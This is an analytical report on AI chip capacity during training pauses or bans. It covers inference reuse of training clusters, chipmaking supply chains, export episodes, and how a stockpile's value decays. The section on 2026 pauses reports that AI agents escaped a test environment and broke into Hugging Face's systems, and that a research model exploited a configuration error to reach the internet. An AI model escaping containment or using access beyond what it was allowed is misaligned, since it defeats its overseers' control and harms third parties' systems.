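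Agents use more of the network than simple chatbots do. They repeatedly reuse the same long context, so operators keep its cache and move it between servers, as SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes. When long conversations fill the HBM, operators also have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. This traffic still does not require thousands of chips to wait for one another.

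A training site may also lack the CPUs that agents need to run tools, or the network connections and backup power needed to serve customers reliably. Its owner may have spent less on backup power because an interrupted training run can restart from its last saved state.

### Comparing chip generations with the Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents count peak arithmetic, so they are a poor measure of decode capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative for Epoch AI in November, the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many agents' requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

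On this index, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, though its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high, according to Nvidia's specifications. An H100, which has less memory, would probably score lower than the H200. The VR200, a Rubin chip, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

A lab that moved 100,000 H200s from training to inference would therefore gain only as much capacity as 12,500 GB300s provide, even though the H200s match about 40,000 GB300s in peak arithmetic performance. Old training clusters can help meet demand for inference, but by much less than their H100-equivalents indicate.

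The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Blackwell chips were the main reason. By mid-2026 they made up about 73% of inference capacity but only half of peak compute.

That gap will probably widen more slowly from now on. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The jump from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large.

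The index measures a chip's potential performance, without accounting for how mature its software is or how efficiently a particular model uses it. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, an open model, the GB300's real throughput was about half the predicted figure. If the H200 came closer to its own prediction, the GB300's advantage over it could be nearer four times than eight.

Nvidia claims a larger advantage than Epoch AI does, saying the GB300 can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 uses about one and a half times as much power as an H200, so Epoch AI's eightfold gain per chip is about 5.3-fold per megawatt. Nvidia sells these chips, and its figure is a maximum for one model at one required speed, with conversations averaging 27,000 tokens. Both estimates still put the H200 much further behind than a comparison of peak arithmetic speeds does.

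### What happened to the chips in the 2026 pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on products for customers continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

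OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", so the company probably had other work for most of its chips. Anthropic's pause that summer was also partial, suspending its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. A lab can replace a few suspended environments with others, so such a pause need not idle any hardware.

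OpenAI's September pause was wider. The company stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and also covered internal inference with the frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October.

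Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI spent a vast amount of computing power on agents that searched its own training environments for security weaknesses. Running those agents is also inference, although no customer paid for it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many chips this took, or whether it moved any chips to serving customers during the pause.

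If the R&D half of OpenAI's end-2025 capacity had stood idle for 11 days, the company would have lost 230 million H100-hours, worth about $630 million at the October 2026 rent for completed rentals. A loss that large gives a lab a strong reason to find other work for its chips. A safety pause can limit the options, however, because a company that considers its newest model too dangerous to train may also not want to run it, leaving the chips to serve only older models.

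### When training sites find no customers

China had many underused AI data centres in early 2025, despite its limited access to advanced chips. MIT Technology Review reported that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the sites were in central and western China, where land and electricity are cheap, and their owners expected to rent them to companies training their own large models. Some of those companies gave up training after DeepSeek released R1 as a free download in January 2025. Demand then moved towards inference, and inference customers preferred data centres near the big cities. In July 2025, Reuters put utilisation at 20% to 30% and reported that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus computing power.

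Distance is only part of the explanation. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a direct connection to a site 2,000 kilometres away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. Real routes are slower, but an H100 takes 700 milliseconds to process the 10,000-token prompt in the earlier calculation. Someone waiting for the next word in a live conversation might notice a poor connection, but it would hardly affect an agent that works on a program for an hour.

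The owners' inexperience was probably at least as much of a problem. Many had joined a boom without knowing who would use their chips or what those customers would need. OpenAI, by contrast, serves around a billion people and could send their requests to a former training cluster. The Chinese case is therefore a better guide to what would happen to companies that only rent out training capacity than to the largest labs. H100 rents in China were rising by early 2026, which also suggests that a surplus can be temporary.

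### Effects on the overhang

Revenue from inference can pay for more chips, which would increase the overhang. At the October 2026 rent, an H100 earned about $20,000 a year above its cash cost, enough to buy a new $40,000 accelerator after two years. If a training ban halved that margin, it would take four years. A sealed cluster earns no revenue, and someone still has to look after it.

Wear is a small loss by comparison. Even if 3% of the hardware failed each year, the overhang would shrink by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude over five years. Inference may be harder on solder joints than steady training, because customer demand rises and falls during the day, but technicians at a working cluster find faults while they can still get replacements.

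Moving training clusters to inference could shrink the stockpile more through early retirement than through wear. Where power is scarce, owners compare chips by output per kilowatt. A GB300 produces about 5.3 times as much per kilowatt as an H200 for agentic inference, but only about 1.7 times as much in peak arithmetic, which is closer to what training needs. H200s would therefore look much worse to their owners under a ban on training, and some owners might scrap them to make room for newer chips, even though the H200s would still have been useful for training when the ban ended. The newer chips would usually more than replace the lost training compute.

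Buyers who expect to run only inference may also choose hardware that can only run inference. Amazon's Trainium3SR system, available in a limited preview since 1 December 2026, runs prefill on an ordinary Trainium3 and decode on a separate chip that keeps data in very fast on-chip memory. Amazon reports up to 2,200 tokens a second from the pair, compared with just over 400 from a Trainium3 alone. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Nvidia has taken over the team behind Groq's inference chip, and that OpenAI runs some of its inference on processors from Cerebras, another specialist chipmaker.

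Such purchases would have to be very common to shrink an overhang much. If compute grew 100-fold over a five-year ban and half of the final stock could do only decode, training compute would still have grown 50-fold, or by 1.7 orders of magnitude instead of two. If nine-tenths of the stock could do only decode, training compute would have grown tenfold. Even then, the specialised chips could help with training by generating the attempts for RL while other chips updated the model.

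Judging the overhang by how many tokens the world can generate would have overstated the growth in raw compute by a factor of about 1.8 in the year to mid-2026. The error would grow over a long ban if buyers kept choosing chips for their inference performance.

### Recalling a cluster to training

To use its chips for training again, a lab must first take them back from its customers. If it has rented them out on multi-year contracts, it must wait for those to expire or pay the customers to leave. If the chips serve its own products, it can raise prices, limit free use or let responses slow down, but each of these costs it revenue. The longer a training ban lasts, the more of the lab's income may depend on the cluster.

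Returning compute to training after the ban would be much easier if chip deliveries continued. A fleet that triples every year doubles in less than eight months, so a lab that had split its compute evenly before the ban could restore that split by sending only new chips to training, without cutting service to any customer. If factories had stopped making chips, the lab could train only by taking chips away from inference.

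The cluster also has to be intact. Owners may have moved racks to other cities, sold switches they no longer needed, or divided the network between tenants. Chips spread across many sites can still do smaller runs and experiments, but slow connections between the sites make it harder to use them for a single large run.

Even an intact cluster needs testing before a frontier training run, because a weak chip or slow cable that affects only a few customers during inference can delay the whole run. Problems in the network between racks may have built up unnoticed for years, because inference hardly used it. Engineers would have to run the whole system under load, replace bad parts and set aside spares.

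Labs resuming training after a ban would also need to update their training software. Hardwareluxx reports that Nvidia's software improvements sped up training in the MLPerf industry benchmark by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware, depending on the model. A lab that had tuned its software only for inference during the ban might have missed gains of that size, and some of the people who could make them up might have left.

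The work could take weeks rather than years if the hardware is sound. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had started training on its first Colossus cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived. OpenAI took 11 days in September to stop, repair its defences and resume, with its staff and clusters still in place. Neither case involved a recall after several years, when missing staff and parts could cause longer delays.

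New safety rules may also use some of the recovered compute. The security controls OpenAI described in Fortune in August add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. If that applied to a whole run, a cluster would do 83% as much training as before. That loss is several times larger than the loss from five years of chip failures at the rate recorded for Delta's H100s.

A government could slow the return of clusters to training by making owners remove the switches between racks during a ban. Most inference would continue, with some loss for agents that move their caches between servers. Before a frontier run, the owner would have to reinstall and test the network, which inspectors could see. A single rack of 72 GPUs could still train small models, so removing the switches would delay the largest runs but would not enforce a ban on all training.

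## Reassigning fabrication, memory and packaging capacity

If orders for accelerators fell to almost nothing, chip plants and memory plants could switch to phones, PCs and ordinary servers within months, because most of the machines are the same. Packaging lines would have far fewer other customers. People disagree about whether a ban on frontier training would reduce orders that much. In 2025 and 2026 Nvidia twice stopped making a chip for China, but both times much of the capacity apparently went to other AI chips.

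### From wafer to server

An accelerator begins at a wafer fab, a factory that builds circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometre process and Rubin on its newer 3-nanometre process. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and AMD use the same families of processes for phone and computer processors, so TSMC could give them Nvidia's capacity if they had designs ready. TSMC would have to finish or scrap any half-made accelerators, because they can't be turned into phone processors.

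C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of the company's 2025 revenue. Processes of 7 nanometres and below accounted for about three-quarters of wafer revenue, so AI's share of revenue from these processes was at most about a quarter, and less if Wei's figure includes packaging. TSMC expected accelerator revenue to grow by more than 50% a year and total revenue by about 30% in 2026, which would raise the upper limit on AI's share to nearly 30%. Nvidia's sales doubled over the year to October, so this estimate may be too low.

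Phone makers could use only some of the freed capacity. Ignoring defects, a wafer holds about 640 phone processors or 65 dies the size of Blackwell's, and each Blackwell accelerator needs two dies. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If four-fifths of that came from accelerators at $43,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the GB300, Nvidia sold about two million. The same wafers could have held about 40 million phone processors, and people buy about 300 million phones a quarter. TSMC would probably have to cut prices, find PC and server customers as well, or leave some machines idle.

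HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, etching vertical channels through the memory chips, then thinning and stacking the chips. According to Micron, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary server memory, so a plant that switched from HBM to server memory would produce far more gigabytes.

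In December 2025, TrendForce reported a forecast that AI would use nearly 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2026, counting HBM and fast graphics memory. Moving all of that capacity to ordinary memory would raise the supply for other uses by about 25%, and moving a fifth of it would raise the supply by 5%. Memory was scarce enough in 2026 that either amount would have sold quickly.

TSMC's CoWoS lines then join the processor and HBM on a thin layer of wiring. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of CoWoS capacity in 2026, Broadcom (which helps produce Google's TPUs) about 15%, and AMD about 11%. AI chips therefore use nearly all of this capacity. Some server and network processors need similar packaging, but phone processors generally use a cheaper kind. TSMC could move some tools to other lines, but it would struggle to find enough work for the rest.

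Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the finished parts into servers. In August 2025 Nvidia said factories were producing about 1,000 GB300 racks a week, or 72,000 accelerators. The research firm IDC found that servers with GPUs accounted for more than half of server revenue that year. The assemblers also build ordinary servers, though ordinary servers don't need the equipment used to test liquid-cooled racks at full power.

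The table gives rough times for a planned switch, assuming the new customer has a finished design and the owner keeps the old equipment.

| Stage | Equipment specific to AI chips | Time to switch to other products | Time to switch back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's circuit pattern | Three to four months | Three to four months, plus any queue |
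| HBM | Tools for channels, stacking and testing | About three months | About six months, plus customer tests |
| Advanced packaging | Much of the line | Months, for the tools that have another use | Weeks to months |
| Server assembly | Rack-testing and liquid-cooling equipment | Weeks | Weeks |

An accelerator needs all four stages, so the slowest one determines when deliveries resume. The slowest would probably be HBM. Samsung needed well over a year to get one generation of its HBM through Nvidia's tests, and a memory maker returning after a long absence could face similar delays.

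### The H20 restriction of April 2025

The H20 was a much slower version of Nvidia's Hopper chip, designed for China to comply with American export limits. Epoch AI estimates that it brought in about 13% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue between February 2024 and April 2025. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April the government added that the rule would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia warned investors it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

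Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter (Nvidia, 2025). At Epoch AI's average 2025 price of about $11,400 per chip, the $2.5 billion is roughly 220,000 chips and the $8 billion is roughly 700,000.

The final charge was $4.5 billion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said it was smaller than expected because the company had reused some materials. Finished H20s were harder to sell elsewhere. The analyst Richard Windsor, cited by Mobile World Live, thought buyers in other markets were unlikely to want a chip with an estimated 14% of the H100's computing speed. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed", Fortune (2025) reported.

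Huang was slightly too pessimistic. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the earlier charge, only 4% of the total. It sold none to customers in China that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

The reserved factory capacity was easier to reuse. The Information reported in July 2025 that Nvidia had cancelled its H20 bookings at TSMC, which had moved the production lines to other customers' chips. Huang estimated that restarting production would take nine months. That is much longer than a wafer spends in a fab, probably because Nvidia would also have needed new places in the queues for memory and packaging.

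The restriction does not seem to have reduced Nvidia's total output for long. Its data-centre revenue rose from $39.1 billion to $41.1 billion in the following quarter, despite the lost Chinese sales. Blackwell production was growing at the time and used a similar TSMC process, so it could use much of the same wafer capacity.

In August 2025 the US government reversed course and announced plans to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if the political problems were resolved. In July, Reuters had reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC to add to a stock of 600,000 to 700,000.

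But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia halted production again in late August, according to The Hans India's *Nvidia Restarts H200 AI Chip Production for China After US Clearance*. Huang's nine-month figure was therefore never properly tested. Nvidia's large stock would have covered several months of sales while the factories restarted, and a similar stock would help a company coming out of a training pause.

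### Did China's H200s make way for Rubin?

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in return for 25% of the revenue. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200's speed at 13 times the H20's. That figure includes the speedup from skipping zeros for the H200 but not for the H20. Without that speedup, the H200 is about seven times as fast. TechInsights estimated that Chinese demand could reach $40 billion to $50 billion if supply were unlimited, and warned that these orders would compete with those of existing customers.

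Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr (2026). Nvidia had asked TSMC to start making more in the second quarter.

On 5 March the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to its Vera Rubin systems. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to All About Industries, a person in Taiwan told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia needed to "move on to what it can achieve with certainty" during a shortage of its more advanced products.

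The halt was almost certainly real. Huang said on 17 March that Nvidia had received Chinese orders and was restarting H200 manufacturing, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). He didn't say where the capacity had gone in the meantime, so the claim that it moved to Rubin still rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

The reported shift from the H200 to Rubin also can't have been a simple swap at the wafer stage. The H200 uses a 4-nanometre process and HBM3E memory, while Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process and HBM4. TSMC has converted some older lines to 3 nanometres because most of the tools are the same, but the conversion took more than loading new masks. Packaging slots and future orders would have been easier to move, so they may account for most of the reported change.

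Exame's *Nvidia paralisa fabricação de chips H200 para China e tem nova estratégia* (2026) reports that Nvidia had 250,000 H200s ready and would need about three months to restore supply. The drop from the 700,000 in stock in the other report is hard to explain, since Nvidia had delivered almost none to China. It may have sold some elsewhere, or the two reports may have counted different things.

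Three months is a third of Huang's estimate for the H20, perhaps because production had stopped only recently. Deliveries took longer because of export licences and Chinese import approvals. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first limited deliveries in August. Each buyer's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

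Neither case shows what TSMC would do if customers stopped buying accelerators in general. China was one of many markets, and Nvidia could sell other AI chips elsewhere. A worldwide ban on frontier training would affect most of the largest buyers at once.

### Whether production follows the labs

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* claims that a pause would cut chip supply, which depends on chipmakers investing according to the demand they expect. Some of the work chipmakers put off would have to be done in sequence, so labs couldn't make up for all of it as soon as the pause ended.

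The essay cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence for this. If manufacturers were too cautious to meet demand during a boom, they would presumably be more cautious after losing orders. A commenter gives two other explanations for the shortage: physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, and the fact that a company with a near-monopoly makes more money by producing less. Either could cause a shortage even if Nvidia expected demand to keep growing.

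Labs have a lot of influence over spending. Nvidia (2026) said in August that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that several frontier labs were now expanding at the same time. This was a sales message, but it supports the essay's argument more than it supports the reply that Nvidia is really a games company. Games, workstations and other local computing brought in only $8.2 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

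A ban could cut orders for new AI hardware by a larger percentage than it cuts the total stock buyers want. As a rough example, suppose the world's stock would otherwise triple in a year, from 100 units to 300. If a ban removed a fifth of the demand, roughly the share the five leading labs use for R&D, buyers would want only 240 units. They would then order 140 new units instead of 200, a 30% cut. If the stock were only going to double, the cut would be 40%.

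This is probably an upper estimate for a ban on the largest runs alone, since labs could continue smaller experiments. Inference would also replace some of the lost demand. In a shortage, waiting customers could take the labs' places in the queue, and factories would stay full until demand fell below their capacity. One commenter on the essay adds that a pause might attract new companies, which would have time to catch up with the leaders before it ended.

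Cloud companies plan to keep buying chips. NVIDIA said in August 2026 that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers would reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business alone had agreed to deploy another two million GPUs by mid-2028. These plans don't settle whether inference would replace lost training demand, because hyperscalers rent many of their chips to AI labs. They may also expect inference to grow because they expect better models. If a ban stopped models from improving, some of that growth might never happen.

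Nvidia could respond to weaker demand by cutting prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, while Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, production costs of $24.1 billion and operating expenses of $8.4 billion. If it had charged half as much for the same products, it would still have made an operating profit of about $15.6 billion.

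After a 30% fall in orders, Nvidia would need 43% more from its remaining customers to return to full production. Halving chip prices might not be enough, because buyers also pay for other components, a building and power. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 in a full GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000, including the other components. Nvidia might also prefer to sell fewer chips at a high margin. Its ability to cut prices makes a collapse in production less likely, but doesn't guarantee that output would stay the same.

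OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September 2026 was too short to test any of this. Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers by $111 billion in the quarter that included the pause. A ban that lasted a year or more would provide clearer evidence.

| What to watch | If production follows the labs | If other demand sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that labs cancel | TSMC gives the capacity to phone and PC chips | Other AI customers take it |
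| Nvidia's prices and shipments | Shipments fall even after price cuts | Prices may fall, but shipments recover |
| Rents for existing accelerators | Fall and stay low | Dip, then recover as inference grows |
| Suppliers' expansion plans | Companies delay equipment and new plants | Companies keep to their schedules |

Falling prices alone would fit either explanation, so shipments matter more. The reason for a fall in shipments also matters, because they could fall even with strong demand if TSMC lost a factory or Nvidia couldn't get enough memory.

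On this evidence, a training ban would most likely slow the growth of production somewhat rather than cause it to collapse. The argument about inference is strong if the ban starts during a shortage, such as the one in 2026, but it would be much weaker if the ban started after investors had lost confidence in AI.

### Short and long interruptions

Even if new orders stopped, chips would keep arriving for about six months as factories finished work in progress, and contracts could sustain production for longer. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and reserve factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, mainly because of multiyear memory deals. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following financial year and $92 billion in the year after that.

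$390 billion would cover more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate of about $29 billion a quarter. Some of the money would help suppliers expand. Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and plans to invest billions at SPIL, another packager, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Kinsus, which makes the boards that packaged chips sit on, is due to increase its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

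A training pause of a few months would therefore probably have little effect on factories. Suppliers would still expect to be paid, and memory makers couldn't sell capacity reserved for Nvidia to someone else without breaking their agreements. But if a memory maker found a better-paying customer, it and Nvidia might both be happy to cancel. A treaty that banned chip production itself could also release everyone from their contracts.

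The contracts would be less reliable if Nvidia's sales collapsed. At the end of July it had about $57 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, compared with $279 billion in supply commitments. It could keep paying suppliers as long as customers bought its chips, but not through years without sales. Suppliers might then accept smaller or later orders rather than push their largest customer into default.

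Chipmakers have cut back quickly in past slumps. When sales of PCs and phones fell in 2022, Micron announced in November that it would start about 20% fewer memory wafers. SK Hynix planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half. TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023. Starting fewer wafers reduces supply within months, while cancelling new equipment mostly affects supply a year or more later.

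In a pause of several years, companies could therefore keep delivering chips at first while dropping the expansion that would have increased later deliveries. Some fabs would switch to other products, and engineers who knew how to stack HBM or package large accelerators might leave. One commenter on the essay expects existing commitments to delay cuts in hardware research for a few years, which also suggests that a long pause would do much more damage than several short ones.

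Regaining capacity could take a few months if the old production lines were intact, but Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years and a new fab takes four to five.

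## How fast a stockpile loses value for frontier training

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as the largest known training run, in 73 days. If xAI had left the chips idle from that month and 1% had failed each year, Colossus would need 77 days for the same run in March 2030. But if the computing speed of the largest clusters grew 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, the leading cluster of 2030 would need only about 18 hours.

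### Absolute and relative value

A stockpile's absolute value for frontier training is the largest run it can perform in a given time:

C = N × F × u × T

A training run performs N × F × u × T operations, where N is the number of working chips, F is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and T is the length of the run in seconds. Colossus could perform 6.8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Five years of losses would reduce that to 6.5 × 10^26 at 1% a year, or 4.4 × 10^26 at 9%. Better algorithms would let an old stock train more capable models with the same number of operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that put this gain at between 3 and 60 times a year.

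Relative value is C divided by the amount of computation the largest cluster of the day could perform in the same time. It falls whenever someone builds a bigger or faster cluster, even if every chip in the stockpile still works.

Nvidia's Volta generation, which includes the V100, lost far more relative value than absolute value. According to Epoch AI, Volta chips supplied 95% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in the third quarter of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024, while their combined speed fell only from about 1.0 × 10^20 to 8.1 × 10^19 operations per second. That fall probably comes from the five-year average chip life that Epoch AI assumes in its model, not from a count of failed chips.

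The relevant measure is relative value for a lab that hopes to lead the field when a pause ends, and absolute value for an inspector who wants to know whether someone could use a hidden stockpile to break a limit on training.

### When the total stock shrinks

The stock of chips changes from one year to the next according to:

K_(t+1) = K_t + P_t - R_t

K is the stock in H100-equivalents, P is the year's production and R is the number of chips that fail or that owners scrap. A chip that one company sells to another leaves the seller's stock but stays in the world's.

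Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI hardware tripled in 2025 to about 15 million H100-equivalents, so factories must have added about 10 million that year. Losing 1% of the new total a year would remove 150,000, and losing 9% would remove 1.35 million. The stock would shrink only if annual production fell from its 2025 level by more than 98% in the first case or by about 86% in the second. Production has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

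The total stock could keep growing even after a deep cut in production. If factories made one million H100-equivalents a year, a stock of 15 million would grow to 15.85 million in the first year at a 1% annual loss rate and shrink to 14.65 million at 9%. If annual production P and the annual loss rate d stay constant, the stock eventually settles at P / d, which is 100 million at 1% and about 11 million at 9%.

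Old chips can lose relative value while the total overhang grows. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it is nearly 16 times as large after three years, and the chips that existed at the start make up about 6% of it.

A lab that resumes training can also use the newer chips that made the old ones obsolete, which weakens the argument that a leftover stockpile is a poor base for a sudden leap. The argument is stronger for a country or lab that loses its supply of new chips while everyone else keeps buying them.

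### How much remains after one, three and five years

If S(t) is the share of chips still working after t years and the comparison stock grows by a factor of g each year, the relative value that remains is:

V(t) = S(t) / g^t

The formula gives a cluster's value as a share of its starting value. A cluster that started at half the leader's size would have half of each percentage in the table. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

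| Growth factor g | Losses a year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 69 years |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 76% | 64% | 7.7 years |
| 1.4 | 1% | 71% | 35% | 18% | 2.0 years |
| 1.4 | 9% | 65% | 28% | 12% | 1.6 years |
| 2.5 | 1% | 40% | 6% | 1.0% | 9 months |
| 2.5 | 9% | 37% | 5% | 0.7% | 8 months |

The last column is calculated as ln 2 / (ln g + λ), where λ is the loss rate. The 69 years in the first row should not be taken literally, because no chip has a failure record nearly that long.

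The 1% loss rate is close to what operators recorded on the Delta supercomputer, while the 9% rate counts interrupted jobs as dead chips and is probably too high. If nobody builds anything better (g = 1), the choice of rate changes the five-year result by 31 percentage points. With g at 2.5, it changes the result by only a third of a percentage point, because growth has already removed nearly all the relative value.

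If g is 1, the largest clusters stay as they are. It would be roughly 1.4 if companies kept replacing their chips but never used more of them, since Pilz and colleagues cite an average improvement of 1.38 times a year in the 16-bit speed of AI chips. They also find that the leading systems' performance per watt improved 1.34 times a year, so g would be similar if power were limited instead.

A value of 2.5 matches recent growth. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown in the data, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July, when the last quarter in the data ended.

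That figure measures growth in sales, while relative value compares one stock of hardware with another. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 new installations grew 2.7-fold and the total stock tripled. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock's growth gradually approaches the same rate, so 2.5 is a reasonable guess for the annual growth factor of the world's stock over the next few years. The largest clusters can grow at a different rate.

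| Comparison | Growth a year | Share left after 3 years, with 1% losses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 6% |
| World's stock of AI compute in 2025 | 3 times | 4% |
| Largest single data centre since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 3% |
| Compute of frontier training runs since 2020 | 5 times | 0.8% |

The first row comes from Pilz and colleagues. The third row converts Epoch AI's finding that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. The fastest figure, also from Epoch AI, is for training runs, which a lab can enlarge by running them longer or giving them a larger share of its chips, as well as by building a bigger cluster.

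According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled more slowly, every 10 months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for better hardware, close to the middle value in the retention table. Most of the recent loss of relative value at the frontier has therefore come from bigger sites rather than better chips. If a treaty stopped sites from growing but let companies keep upgrading them, old clusters would fall behind much more slowly.

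By late 2026, the original Colossus's 200,000 chips had about 15% of the 16-bit performance of its successor, Colossus 2, less than two years after they had made up the world's leading system. Colossus 2 held 550,000 Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Summit, the leader in 2019, fell behind more slowly. Pilz and colleagues find that Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance by March 2025, which implies growth of about 1.9 times a year. They also note that several systems from 2017 and 2018 were unusually large for their time, so Summit started with a large lead.

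The growth rate of the largest clusters would probably change during an interruption. Suppose they grew 2.5-fold in the first year, as factories worked through their orders, then 1.4-fold in the second year and not at all after that. After five years, a stockpile would keep 27% of its relative value with annual losses of 1%, or 18% with annual losses of 9%. If the largest clusters instead grew 2.5-fold every year, it would keep about 1%.

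### How a fleet ages when deliveries stop

Fast growth keeps a fleet young. If deliveries grow by a factor of g each year and few chips have died, the share of the fleet that is less than a years old is:

1 - g^(-a)

Deliveries are growing 2.5-fold a year, so 60% of the fleet is under one year old and 84% is under two. The average age is 1.1 years. Only 1% of the chips are more than five years old, so owners would lose little capacity if every chip failed at five years.

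OpenAI's fleet has probably been at least this young. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's power capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If OpenAI filled the new capacity with new chips, then at the end of 2025 about two-thirds of its fleet, by power, was less than a year old and nine-tenths was less than two years old.

When deliveries stop, the existing chips keep aging and no new ones arrive to lower the average age. The table starts with a fleet that has grown 2.5-fold a year. The two age columns ignore losses, while the last column uses the lifespans in Epoch AI's early-2025 model, which average five years.

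| Years since deliveries stopped | Average age | Chips over five years old | Still working, at 1% losses a year | Still working, if lives average five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 years | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 3% | 99% | 96% |
| 3 | 4.1 years | 16% | 97% | 73% |
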